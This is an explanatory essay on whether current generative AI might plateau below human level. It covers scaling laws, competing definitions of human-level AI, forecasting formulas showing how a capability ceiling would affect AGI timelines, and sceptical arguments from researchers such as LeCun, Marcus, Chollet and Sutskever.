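# Will current generative AI plateau below human level, and what would that do to AI timelines?

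## What is meant by the current paradigm, a plateau and human level

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code, images and other material after training on very large collections of examples. The most capable systems, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers set during training. They have improved quickly since about 2020, as companies applied more computing power ("compute") to them and found ways to use it better. Some researchers expect the same method to produce AI that matches skilled people across professional work, while others expect a plateau, meaning that the gains level off before that point. This disagreement matters for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone of this kind, because nearly all of them are based on the assumption that the present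 method can reach it.

People who argue about whether current generative AI will plateau below human level often use "current paradigm", "plateau" and "human level" in different senses, which causes part of their disagreement.

### How developers build a present-day model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect text, most of it written by people. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes one collection that was a little over half web pages, 30% books, 10% news, and the rest program code and Wikipedia. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats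 this over trillions of tokens. The task is simple, but a network has to learn some chemistry to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which trains it on scores. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and training makes the token sequences in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can learn methods that its human text did not contain. But the technique needs a way to check answers. Programs can test code but mostly cannot check a legal strategy or a hiring decision, so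 developers fall back on ratings by people or other models, which are noisier. The technique also needs some successes to start from, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails.

The trained model can use more compute when answering by writing intermediate text before its reply. This text is sometimes many thousands of tokens long and may include a plan, a calculation, a check, or a fresh start after a mistake. Each token becomes input for the next, so a longer text means a longer computation. Reinforcement learning makes the useful kinds of intermediate text more frequent.

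Developers then wrap the model in a program that acts on its output. When the model writes a command to search the web, run code or edit a file, the program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. A model that works in such a loop until it completes a task is called an agent. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent that works out on Monday how a client keeps its accounts can use that knowledge on Tuesday only if it was saved in a note. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training, like the improvement a person makes on the job. One of the main disputes is whether saved notes can substitute for it.

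### What the scaling law measures

Much of the confidence in this method rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. The error in question is the loss: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

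$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The term with $A$ is the penalty for the network's finite size, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast that penalty shrinks as the network grows. $B$ and $\beta$ play the same roles for finite data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

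DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the result. Its size penalty is 0.083 and its data penalty is 0.163, which gives a reducible loss of 0.247 (after rounding) and a total loss of 1.937. Raising both parameters and tokens tenfold would raise training compute, which is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, a hundredfold. The size penalty would shrink by a factor of $10^{0.34}$, or 2.19, to 0.038, and the data penalty by a factor of $10^{0.28}$, or 1.91, to 0.086. This would halve the reducible loss to 0.124, but the total would fall only to 1.814. The geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%, and an ideal predictor would reach only 18%.

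The constants themselves have since changed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, as its developers confirmed, and rounding $\beta$ had added a further bias. Both sets of constants give the same general picture:

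| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, 2022 constants | Reducible loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 0.030 |

However, the correction raised the floor $E$ by about 0.13, roughly as much as the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Limits read off a fitted curve therefore call for caution, especially because the larger rows of the table lie far outside the range of models in the fit.

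Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute enlarge the model 5.5 times and the data only 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, and trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter. Their published constants imply a ratio of about 70, but the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give about 20, which matches Chinchilla's training. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best ratio hardly changes as budgets grow, as a derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer then costs less.

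The formula predicts loss, not ability. Loss averages over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant, so the few that decide whether a proof works barely affect it. Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each of 100 necessary steps right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Small gains in prediction can therefore bring large gains in ability, or none if they fall on tokens that the task does not need. Chinchilla is a mild example of a small gain in prediction bringing a larger gain in ability. DeepMind trained it with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Using the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's, but it improved on Gopher by more than 7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The formula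 also covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools all change what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate the question of how much compute there will be from the question of how compute turns into capability. They call the second question hard to answer. They note that scaling laws have predicted capabilities well over limited ranges, but that simple versions have also broken down.

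### Ceiling, slowdown and input limit

"Plateau" in ordinary use means a long stretch with little gain. At least three different things could produce one.

A ceiling is a level of capability that the current paradigm cannot pass, whatever resources it gets. Suppose developers raise training compute a hundredfold, then a hundredfold again. Loss falls as the formula predicts, but the success rate on projects that take a professional a month stays at one in five after each increase, and rival companies with different budgets get the same result. That would be good evidence of a ceiling. A flat line on a single benchmark would be weak evidence, because scores have to flatten as they near 100%, and faulty questions can flatten them sooner.

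In a slowdown, capability keeps improving, but each gain takes more resources or time than the last. The success rate on the month-long projects might rise from 20% to 30% with the first hundredfold increase in compute and to 35% with the second. Pretraining loss already behaves this way. Using the 2022 constants, the first hundredfold increase lowers it by 0.123 and the next by 0.061. Whether capability follows the same pattern is an open question. Genewein and colleagues give a range of outcomes, from slow progress if each equal step in capability needs a fixed multiple of compute to exponential growth if capability rises in proportion to compute.

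Under an input limit, the method still works, but progress stops because compute, data, power or money stops growing. Capability plotted against time goes flat, as it would under a ceiling. When capability is plotted against compute, the newest models still fall on the old curve, bunched together at its end. The practical difference is large, because another power station or funding round restarts progress under an input limit but not under a ceiling.

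Real cases may be harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If human level needed ten thousand times today's training compute, reaching it at that rate would take between six and seven years. If the money ran out after three, the method would stop short of a level it could have reached, and from outside this would look much like a ceiling. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, separates the possibilities in its list of reasons for later dates: AI might hit a wall, might find the top of the human range harder to climb than the bottom because there is less training data there, or might run into a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028. Many other writers say only that progress will "hit a wall", which could describe any of these.

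### Narrow and broad readings of "paradigm"

What it means for the current paradigm to plateau also depends on what the paradigm includes. The narrowest definition covers only pretraining, in which larger networks are trained on more text to reach a lower loss. The broadest covers any large network that gets its abilities from training. The same forecast can therefore predict a plateau under the narrow definition but not under the broad one.

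For example, if developers run out of text, Genewein and colleagues suggest that they may get past the shortage of good data by training models on records of the models' own activity, in simulations and in the real world. If this works, someone with the narrow reading will say that the paradigm hit its limit and a new one replaced it, while someone with the broad reading will say that the same paradigm continued, even though they agree on what happened and when. They could also disagree about whether a future network that updates its parameters each night from the day's work is a new paradigm or just another training trick. Gradual change makes the line even harder to draw. According to Genewein and colleagues, most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes that added up, and breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, were rare.

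For forecasting, the most useful definition of the current paradigm is an intermediate one that covers the whole process described above: large networks, pretraining on human-made data, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. It includes what companies already do and excludes what nobody has yet made work at scale, particularly continual learning. Under this definition, it is still a substantive question whether systems built this way can do work that takes a person months or years to learn.

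### Definitions of human level

The remaining term varies most. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *My AI Opinions* sets the bar at the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In the debate about plateaus, a workable middle standard is the ability to do any mainly non-physical professional task as well as a skilled person. Three other definitions underlie much of the forecasting:

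| Definition | Work covered | Standard to meet | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At most five times human labour |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
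| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Coding at the leading AI company | Worth more to the company than its human software engineers | None in the definition |

The top row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. Its definition is demanding chiefly because of the word "every". A system that beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but only half of all architects would not meet it. Nor would a system that reached the median everywhere, though Genewein and colleagues would call that system AGI. AI that plateaued "below human level" in this sense could still do a great deal of the world's office work.

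AI Impacts, a research group, has used its definition of human level in several surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording as "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore jobs where being human matters in itself, such as jury service, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption. Taken literally, this definition is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's, since it includes physical work and allows no exceptions and no extra cost.

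Respondents probably did not take it literally. The same survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive close together, but the forecasts put them about 70 years apart. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, the gap was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but one of their guesses is that people read the question about occupations as being about adoption, despite its wording. That mistake would be easy to make, since even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. The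 gap is larger than most of the differences people argue about in debates over plateaus.

The automated coder is a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast, describes it as full automation of coding. A later update from the project defines it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. An AI could meet this milestone without being any good at law, medicine or management, or even at deciding which experiments to run. Coding also has unusually many tasks that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. AI could therefore plateau above the automated coder but well below the other two definitions, in which case a company would have handed all its programming to AI while still needing people for much of its other work.

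## Why a ceiling would override the other assumptions in a timeline

To make a quantitative timeline, a forecaster usually picks a milestone, estimates how far today's systems are from it, and estimates how fast AI is moving towards it. Genewein and colleagues give a typical estimate of the speed. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. These effects compound, so multiplying them gives 11.25-fold growth a year in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold. Many forecasters also include an automation speedup, the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress as a whole.

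All of these are rates. They determine how soon AI gets to any point on its path, but the path may end before the milestone. Let $E(t)$ be effective compute at time $t$, let $g$ be the function that turns effective compute into capability, and let $H$ be human level. The forecast date is the time $T$ at which

$$g(E(T)) = H$$

Faster compute growth, better algorithms and an automation speedup all make $E$ rise sooner, which brings $T$ closer. But if $g$ levels off below $H$, the equation has no solution, however fast $E$ grows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point, that for people who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits, it is premature to ask how fast AI will improve after reaching human level. The review describes whether scaling is enough as arguably the central disagreement in the field.

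In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) illustrates the argument, which he used to accept, with an analogy. People who want to reach the moon can build taller and taller towers, then switch to a hot-air balloon, which goes much higher, but neither will get them there, however fast they build. He objects that known physics explains why towers and balloons fail, while nobody has found a comparable law for language models. The argument therefore establishes what a ceiling would do to a timeline but leaves open whether there is one.

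### A worked example

Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and rises 10 points a year, and human level is 140. AI reaches human level in 4 years, or in 2 if AI assistance doubles the pace. Now suppose the current paradigm has a ceiling at 125. Doubling the pace cuts the time to the ceiling from 2.5 years to 1.25, but the index never reaches 140. With a tenfold speedup, the index would reach 125 in three months and stay there.

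Nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the index until it reached 125. After two years at the normal pace, it stands at 120 in both. Proof that AI had doubled the pace would not distinguish them either, because the index would then climb from 100 to 120 in one year with or without a ceiling just ahead.

The result depends on the index stopping completely. If it merely slows to 1 point a year after 125, the wait for human level is long but finite, and a doubled pace halves it:

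| What happens after 125 | Wait for 140, normal pace | Wait for 140, doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| No change: 10 points a year | 4 years | 2 years |
| Slowdown: 1 point a year | 17.5 years | 8.75 years |
| Ceiling: no further gain | Never | Never |

Doubling the pace saves 8.75 years in the slowdown and 2 years without it. A forecaster who mistakes a slowdown for a ceiling would therefore dismiss speedups in the case where they save the most time. If the index stopped at 125 because of an input limit, such as running out of money for new data centres, better algorithms would still raise it by getting more out of existing machines.

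A single index can also pass 140 while AI is still below human level, because human level across professional work requires every important skill at once. If the current paradigm had a ceiling on only one skill, such as learning a job over several months, gains in other skills could still raise the average that high.

### Treating the ceiling as uncertain

Since nobody knows whether a ceiling exists, a forecaster has to give it a probability. The chance that AI reaches human level by some date is then

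$$P = (1-p)\,q + p\,r'$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the current paradigm has a ceiling below human level, and $q$ is the chance that AI reaches human level by the date if there is no such ceiling. If there is one, reaching human level requires a successor paradigm, a new way of building AI, and $r'$ is the chance that a successor reaches it by the date.

Take $p = 0.4$, $q = 0.7$ and $r' = 0.1$. The first term is 0.42 and the second is 0.04, so $P$ is 0.46. If the forecaster then learns that AI is speeding up research more than expected and raises $q$ to 0.85, $P$ rises to 0.55. Even if $q$ rose to 1, $P$ would only be 0.64. In general, $P$ cannot exceed $1 - p(1-r')$ for fixed $p$ and $r'$.

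How much $p$ matters to a forecast depends on $q$. At the starting values, a 10-point change in either one moves the result by 6 points, so $p$ is no more important than $q$. The same change in $p$ moves the result by 7.5 points when $q$ is 0.85, and by 9 when $q$ is 1. The ceiling therefore matters more to people who are confident that progress will be fast, because it would change their forecasts more.

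The effect on median dates is larger. The median is the date by which $P$ reaches 50%. Suppose that $q$ rises by 10 points a year and reaches certainty after ten years, while $r'$ rises by only 1 point a year. Then suppose that AI assistance doubles the pace of the current paradigm, so that $q$ rises by 20 points a year, but does nothing for the search for a successor:

| Chance of a ceiling ($p$) | Median wait, normal pace | Median wait, current paradigm twice as fast |
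|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.2 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.4 | 7.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.6 | 16.7 years | 16.7 years |
| 0.8 | 37.5 years | 37.5 years |

The speedup roughly halves the median wait when $p$ is 0.4 but doesn't change it when $p$ is 0.6. At 0.6, success without a ceiling can contribute at most 0.4 of the 0.5 probability needed to reach the median. The other 0.1 has to come from a successor, which takes until $r'$ reaches one in six. Two forecasters could agree about every rate and still have medians more than a decade apart because one puts the chance of a ceiling slightly below one half and the other slightly above it.

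A median can also fall in a period the forecaster considers unlikely. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on computer systems that might have subjective experience, some respondents said their answers were based on AGI arriving either soon or not for a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* links the view that present architectures are sufficient to AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the view that deep learning has fundamental limits to the 2050s or later. Someone who gives these two views even odds could end up with a median around 2040, which neither view predicts. The review also describes an intermediate group who expect targeted innovations to close the gap by the mid-2030s or 2040s. In the formula, these people may accept a high $p$ but expect $r'$ to rise quickly.

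### What a ceiling does to each assumption

At the tenfold annual rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. Genewein and colleagues point out that for each copy of today's AI that developers run now, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. Under a ceiling, this growth would increase the number of copies but not their capability. A firm could run a million copies of the system at 125 where it now runs one, and together they would do far more of the work that a system at 125 can do.

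Enough copies might also do together what none can do alone, as a company can design an aircraft that no single employee could. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collectives of AI systems could pass human level even if each system stalled near it. If so, the individual limit would not be a ceiling on the paradigm, because developers could get past it by adding resources, in this case more copies. Anyone who argues for a ceiling therefore has to explain why a large, well-organised group would also lack the missing ability.

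**Algorithmic efficiency.** Researchers usually measure efficiency as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, often that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By that measure, algorithms can improve for decades without anyone learning whether a higher level is reachable. AI would still get cheaper under a ceiling. Using a cautious estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut computing costs fourfold each year, Genewein and colleagues calculate that a job costing \$1 billion today would cost about \$250,000 in six years and just under \$1,000 in ten. They expect large-scale automation of today's AI-capable work even if the best systems hardly improve, unless much of that work turns out to need ever larger models.

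Efficiency research may also produce a method that removes the ceiling. The forecaster should count that possibility towards $r'$, because steady gains in training efficiency are not evidence that such a method is near.

**Extrapolated time horizons.** Many forecasts use measurements by METR, a research non-profit. METR gives AI systems 228 software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and forecasters extend the curve until it reaches tasks that take people a month or more.

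Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates play no part in calculating a horizon. The exponential appears only when someone plots the horizons against time, so it is an observed pattern with no theory to predict where it ends. They also found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling in the easier range is therefore a poor guide to how far AI still has to go.

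A curve that levels off can fit the same measurements. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Their simplest curve reached its inflection point, after which gains shrink, in June 2025. A second version multiplied two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for trained reasoning, on the theory that reasoning took over as the source of growth when gains from the underlying model were running out. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off while the exponential keeps doubling.

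Ge and colleagues conclude that data alone cannot rule out either future. They acknowledge that their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian later still found exponential growth in a METR series that runs to May 2026, which counts against the simplest curve. But that series ends before the two-part version would have diverged from the exponential. A long exponential record therefore lowers $p$ somewhat, mainly by ruling out ceilings at levels AI has already passed.

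**Automation speedup.** In the formula, a speedup of the current paradigm acts only through $q$, so however large a speedup a forecaster assumes, the result in the example never exceeds 0.64. Unlike growth in hardware spending, this speedup comes from AI itself, so its size depends on how capable AI becomes before it stops improving.

**Deliberate pauses.** Genewein and colleagues list accidents, misuse and public backlash as possible reasons for a deliberate slowdown, which international competition might override. Without a ceiling, a one-year pause moves human level in the worked example from 4 years away to 5. With a ceiling at 125, the pause only delays reaching the ceiling. The effect of a pause on the forecast shrinks as $p$ grows. If a pause lowers $q$ from 0.7 to 0.5, $P$ falls by 12 points when $p$ is 0.4, but by only 4 points when $p$ is 0.8. A ban on very large training runs might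 also raise $r'$ by pushing researchers towards new methods, or lower it by cutting the funding and AI assistance that such research depends on.

A ceiling on AI capability would leave adoption largely intact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the first appearance of a capability from its use in ordinary products and from its effects on society. These stages can be far apart. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, firms could spend years finding uses for it. Carlini describes a plateau in which models become cheaper and faster and spread into many more products, and considers that important, though not enough to change the future of humanity. Growing sales and falling employment in some occupations would therefore be weak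 evidence against a ceiling. They would still matter to $r'$, because revenue pays for research into alternatives.

### Where the ceiling lies

A ceiling makes speedups irrelevant only if it is low enough. Suppose AI begins to help with research at 115 on the index, and from then on doubles the pace of everything researchers do, including the search for a successor paradigm. Suppose also that researchers without this help would need 20 years after hitting a ceiling to find the successor, which then climbs at the old rate of 10 points a year.

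| Ceiling of the current paradigm | Wait for 140 with no speedup | Wait if current-paradigm AI doubles the pace above 115 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 24 years | 24 years |
| 125 | 24 years | 12.75 years |
| 150 | 4 years | 2.75 years |

If current AI has a ceiling of 110, it never reaches 115, where the assumed speedup begins. People then have to find its successor unaided, and their search takes just as long whether the assumed speedup is twofold or fiftyfold. The successor might accelerate its own progress after passing 115, but that would save at most 2.5 of the 24 years.

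This case could still hold even though, as Genewein and colleagues note, today's systems already make some AI research faster, for instance by speeding up coding. Faster coding may do little to help researchers find an architecture that can reach AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a strong form of the sceptical view, in which current systems cannot reach AGI and also cannot invent the architecture that would, because that takes conceptual leaps they do not reliably make. If this is right, AI could double the output of every engineer at a laboratory and leave $r'$ almost unchanged.

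With the ceiling at 125, AI stops short of human level but can still help find its replacement. The index reaches the ceiling after 2 years instead of 2.5, the search takes 10 years instead of 20, and the last 15 points take nine months. Genewein and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that AI less capable than AGI may still accelerate the research that gets past the limits of neural networks. In the formula, $r'$ therefore depends on the speedup too. If AI assistance raises $q$ to 0.85 and $r'$ from 0.1 to 0.3, $P$ is 0.63 instead of 0.55, and its upper limit rises from 0.64 to 0.72. Doubling the pace of the search would also cut the median wait in the table at $p = 0.6$ from 16.7 years to 8.3.

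How much AI speeds up the search depends on how much of the work it can accelerate. If AI doubles the pace of only half the work, and the other half is waiting for experiments or for an idea that only people are likely to have, a 20-year search takes 15 years, and no speedup of the first half can bring it below 10. The speedup is also hard to estimate from past data because, according to Genewein and colleagues, predicting true paradigm shifts is close to impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues more confidently that a new paradigm would come soon, partly because AI would help find it and the computers to train it already exist.

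If the ceiling is 150, AI reaches human level before it stops improving, and every rate in the timeline has its full effect on when that happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that no process can grow forever, but this gives no reason to put the limit at 125 rather than 150 or 500. A limit above human level would matter for forecasts of later milestones, such as AI that outperforms whole organisations.

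The same ceiling can determine the date of one milestone and have no effect on another, because the three cases depend on where the ceiling lies relative to the milestone. If the automated coder corresponded to 120 on the index, a ceiling at 125 would not affect its date, but the date for AI that can do every professional task would depend on the successor. A forecaster therefore needs a separate $p$ for each milestone, and $p$ should be higher for more demanding milestones.

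## The case that language models will stop short of human level

A forecaster who puts a high probability on a ceiling needs a reason to think that one exists and lies below the milestone. The best-known sceptics argue that professional work depends on some ability that present training does not produce, though they disagree about which one. A missing ability implies a ceiling only if more training of the same kind would also fail to produce it and no workaround could replace it. Some of the sceptics' arguments are much stronger than others.

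### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told AFP that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported. He still held this view in September 2026, when the French outlet Alliancy quoted him calling LLMs "not a viable path" (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

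His argument is mainly about planning. A planner in his sense needs a world model, which is a function that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f$ the world model and $C$ a cost that is low when the goal is near. Planning then means solving

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n} C(s_{n+1}) \quad \text{where} \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

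The planner can use $f$ to test thousands of action sequences before it acts in the world. A language model has no separate $f$ and does not run this kind of search. It writes a plan one token at a time, like any other text, and whatever it has learned about the consequences of actions is spread across the parameters that predict tokens.

LeCun doubts that more text would help, because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and handling things. A chapter on robotics in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, similarly argues that writers omit the everyday knowledge they expect readers to share (AAAI 2025). It adds that a system that only observes usually learns correlations, while one that acts can test its model of cause and effect.

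He has also argued that errors compound. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. But models that reason at length often correct themselves, so many of their errors are not irretrievable. A model that corrects nine errors in ten has in effect cut $e$ tenfold. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper bound on accumulated error when distant parts of the output depend little on each other, as in much program code, and a lower bound when they depend on each other heavily, as in free-form writing. Regular checks by a reliable verifier reduce the error.

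These arguments were more persuasive against the chatbots of 2023 than they are against agents. An agent that edits a file and runs the tests gets feedback on its own actions, and reinforcement learning trains on that feedback. In software, the computer can serve as $f$, since the agent can try a change on a copy and then discard the copy. Developers can build similar simulators for chip design or bookkeeping. But nobody has a simulator that shows whether a client will accept a settlement, so for that the model has only what it learned from text.

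AAAI's robotics chapter also accepts that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes. Human level here covers only non-physical work, so clumsiness in the physical world matters less than LeCun's examples suggest. Weak vision would still matter in architecture or radiology. The best model in Stanford's latest AI Index read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

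### Unfamiliar cases

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks do well close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. A rough explanation for language models would be that training strengthens whichever continuation usually follows a given kind of text, so the common pattern can outweigh an unusual detail that reverses the normal answer.

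A question that spread online in February 2026, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, shows the effect. People normally walk that distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. R&D World reports that the company Opper put the question once to each of 53 models, and 42 recommended walking. Yubo Li and colleagues later found that, in six open-source models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car.

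Developers can train a model on the car-wash question once they know about it, but there are more unusual combinations of circumstances than any set of examples could cover. Thirty independent yes-or-no circumstances give more than a billion combinations, and a legal dispute may have more than thirty. Thane Ruthenis goes further than Marcus in *A Bear Case* (2025). In his view, a language model can solve only the problems whose solutions were in its training data and close variants of them. If so, a model might succeed at one task and fail at a nearly identical one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second.

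The car-wash result is poor evidence of a ceiling, though, because 11 of the 53 models got it right using the same general method. IBM's online magazine, IBM Think, also argued that the question was partly a matter of ambiguous intent. Marcus's argument doesn't depend on this example, because he expects there will always be another such question. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he rejected the claim that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

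The usual workarounds are automatic tests, review by a second model and approval by a person. They work well when mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 contracts and gets 980 right. If it marks 50 as doubtful and all 20 errors are among them, a lawyer only has to read those 50. If the errors could be anywhere, the lawyer has to read all 1,000 and the firm saves little. R&D World describes a small example of an error the AI didn't flag. A user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and got the answer "10 minutes and 12 seconds". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Adding one would fix timing, but a dependable assistant would have said that it couldn't time the run.

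### Efficient learning

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, objects to treating skill as a measure of intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty of the generalisation}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

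AI could score very well on established tasks and still be unable to replace the people who handle new ones, if it needs far more examples than they do to learn. Suppose two systems both score 90% on a tax exam, one after studying 50 worked cases and the other after studying 5 million. If the government then rewrites the tax code, the first system needs another 50 cases, which a firm can put together in a week, while the second needs 5 million that do not yet exist. Much professional work similarly involves new problems with few past examples to learn from.

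Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who does well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours. He would expect a student who does well after only 100 hours to have a better career. He thinks current training produces models like the first student, partly because companies design reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes that covers the interview, he believes a hundredfold increase in compute might help but would not transform what models can do. He therefore expects progress to depend on research again, as it did before about 2020.

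Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is very roughly a trillion words, or between four and five thousand times as many. One objection to this comparison is that evolution did much of a person's learning in advance, so pretraining should be compared to evolution, not childhood. After pretraining, a model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Sutskever answers that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This seems to me his hardest point to dismiss, but it shows only that people have a better learning method, not that a worse method needs more data than developers can get.

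Developers could accept the inefficiency and build training tasks for one occupation after another. If each of 500 office occupations had 200 kinds of task, developers would need 100,000 sets of exercises, which would be expensive but possible for companies with these budgets. This approach fails where nobody can score the exercises, or where the work changes faster than developers can rebuild them. Models also seem to be getting better at handling unfamiliar tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best score verified by the ARC Prize Foundation under its standard conditions rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

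### Learning on the job

Patel himself thinks the main obstacle is continual learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees, and told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. A new employee is often of little use in the first month but valuable after six, because they have learned from corrections and failures and come to know their colleagues. A model with fixed parameters has the same abilities in the sixth month as in the first, plus any saved notes.

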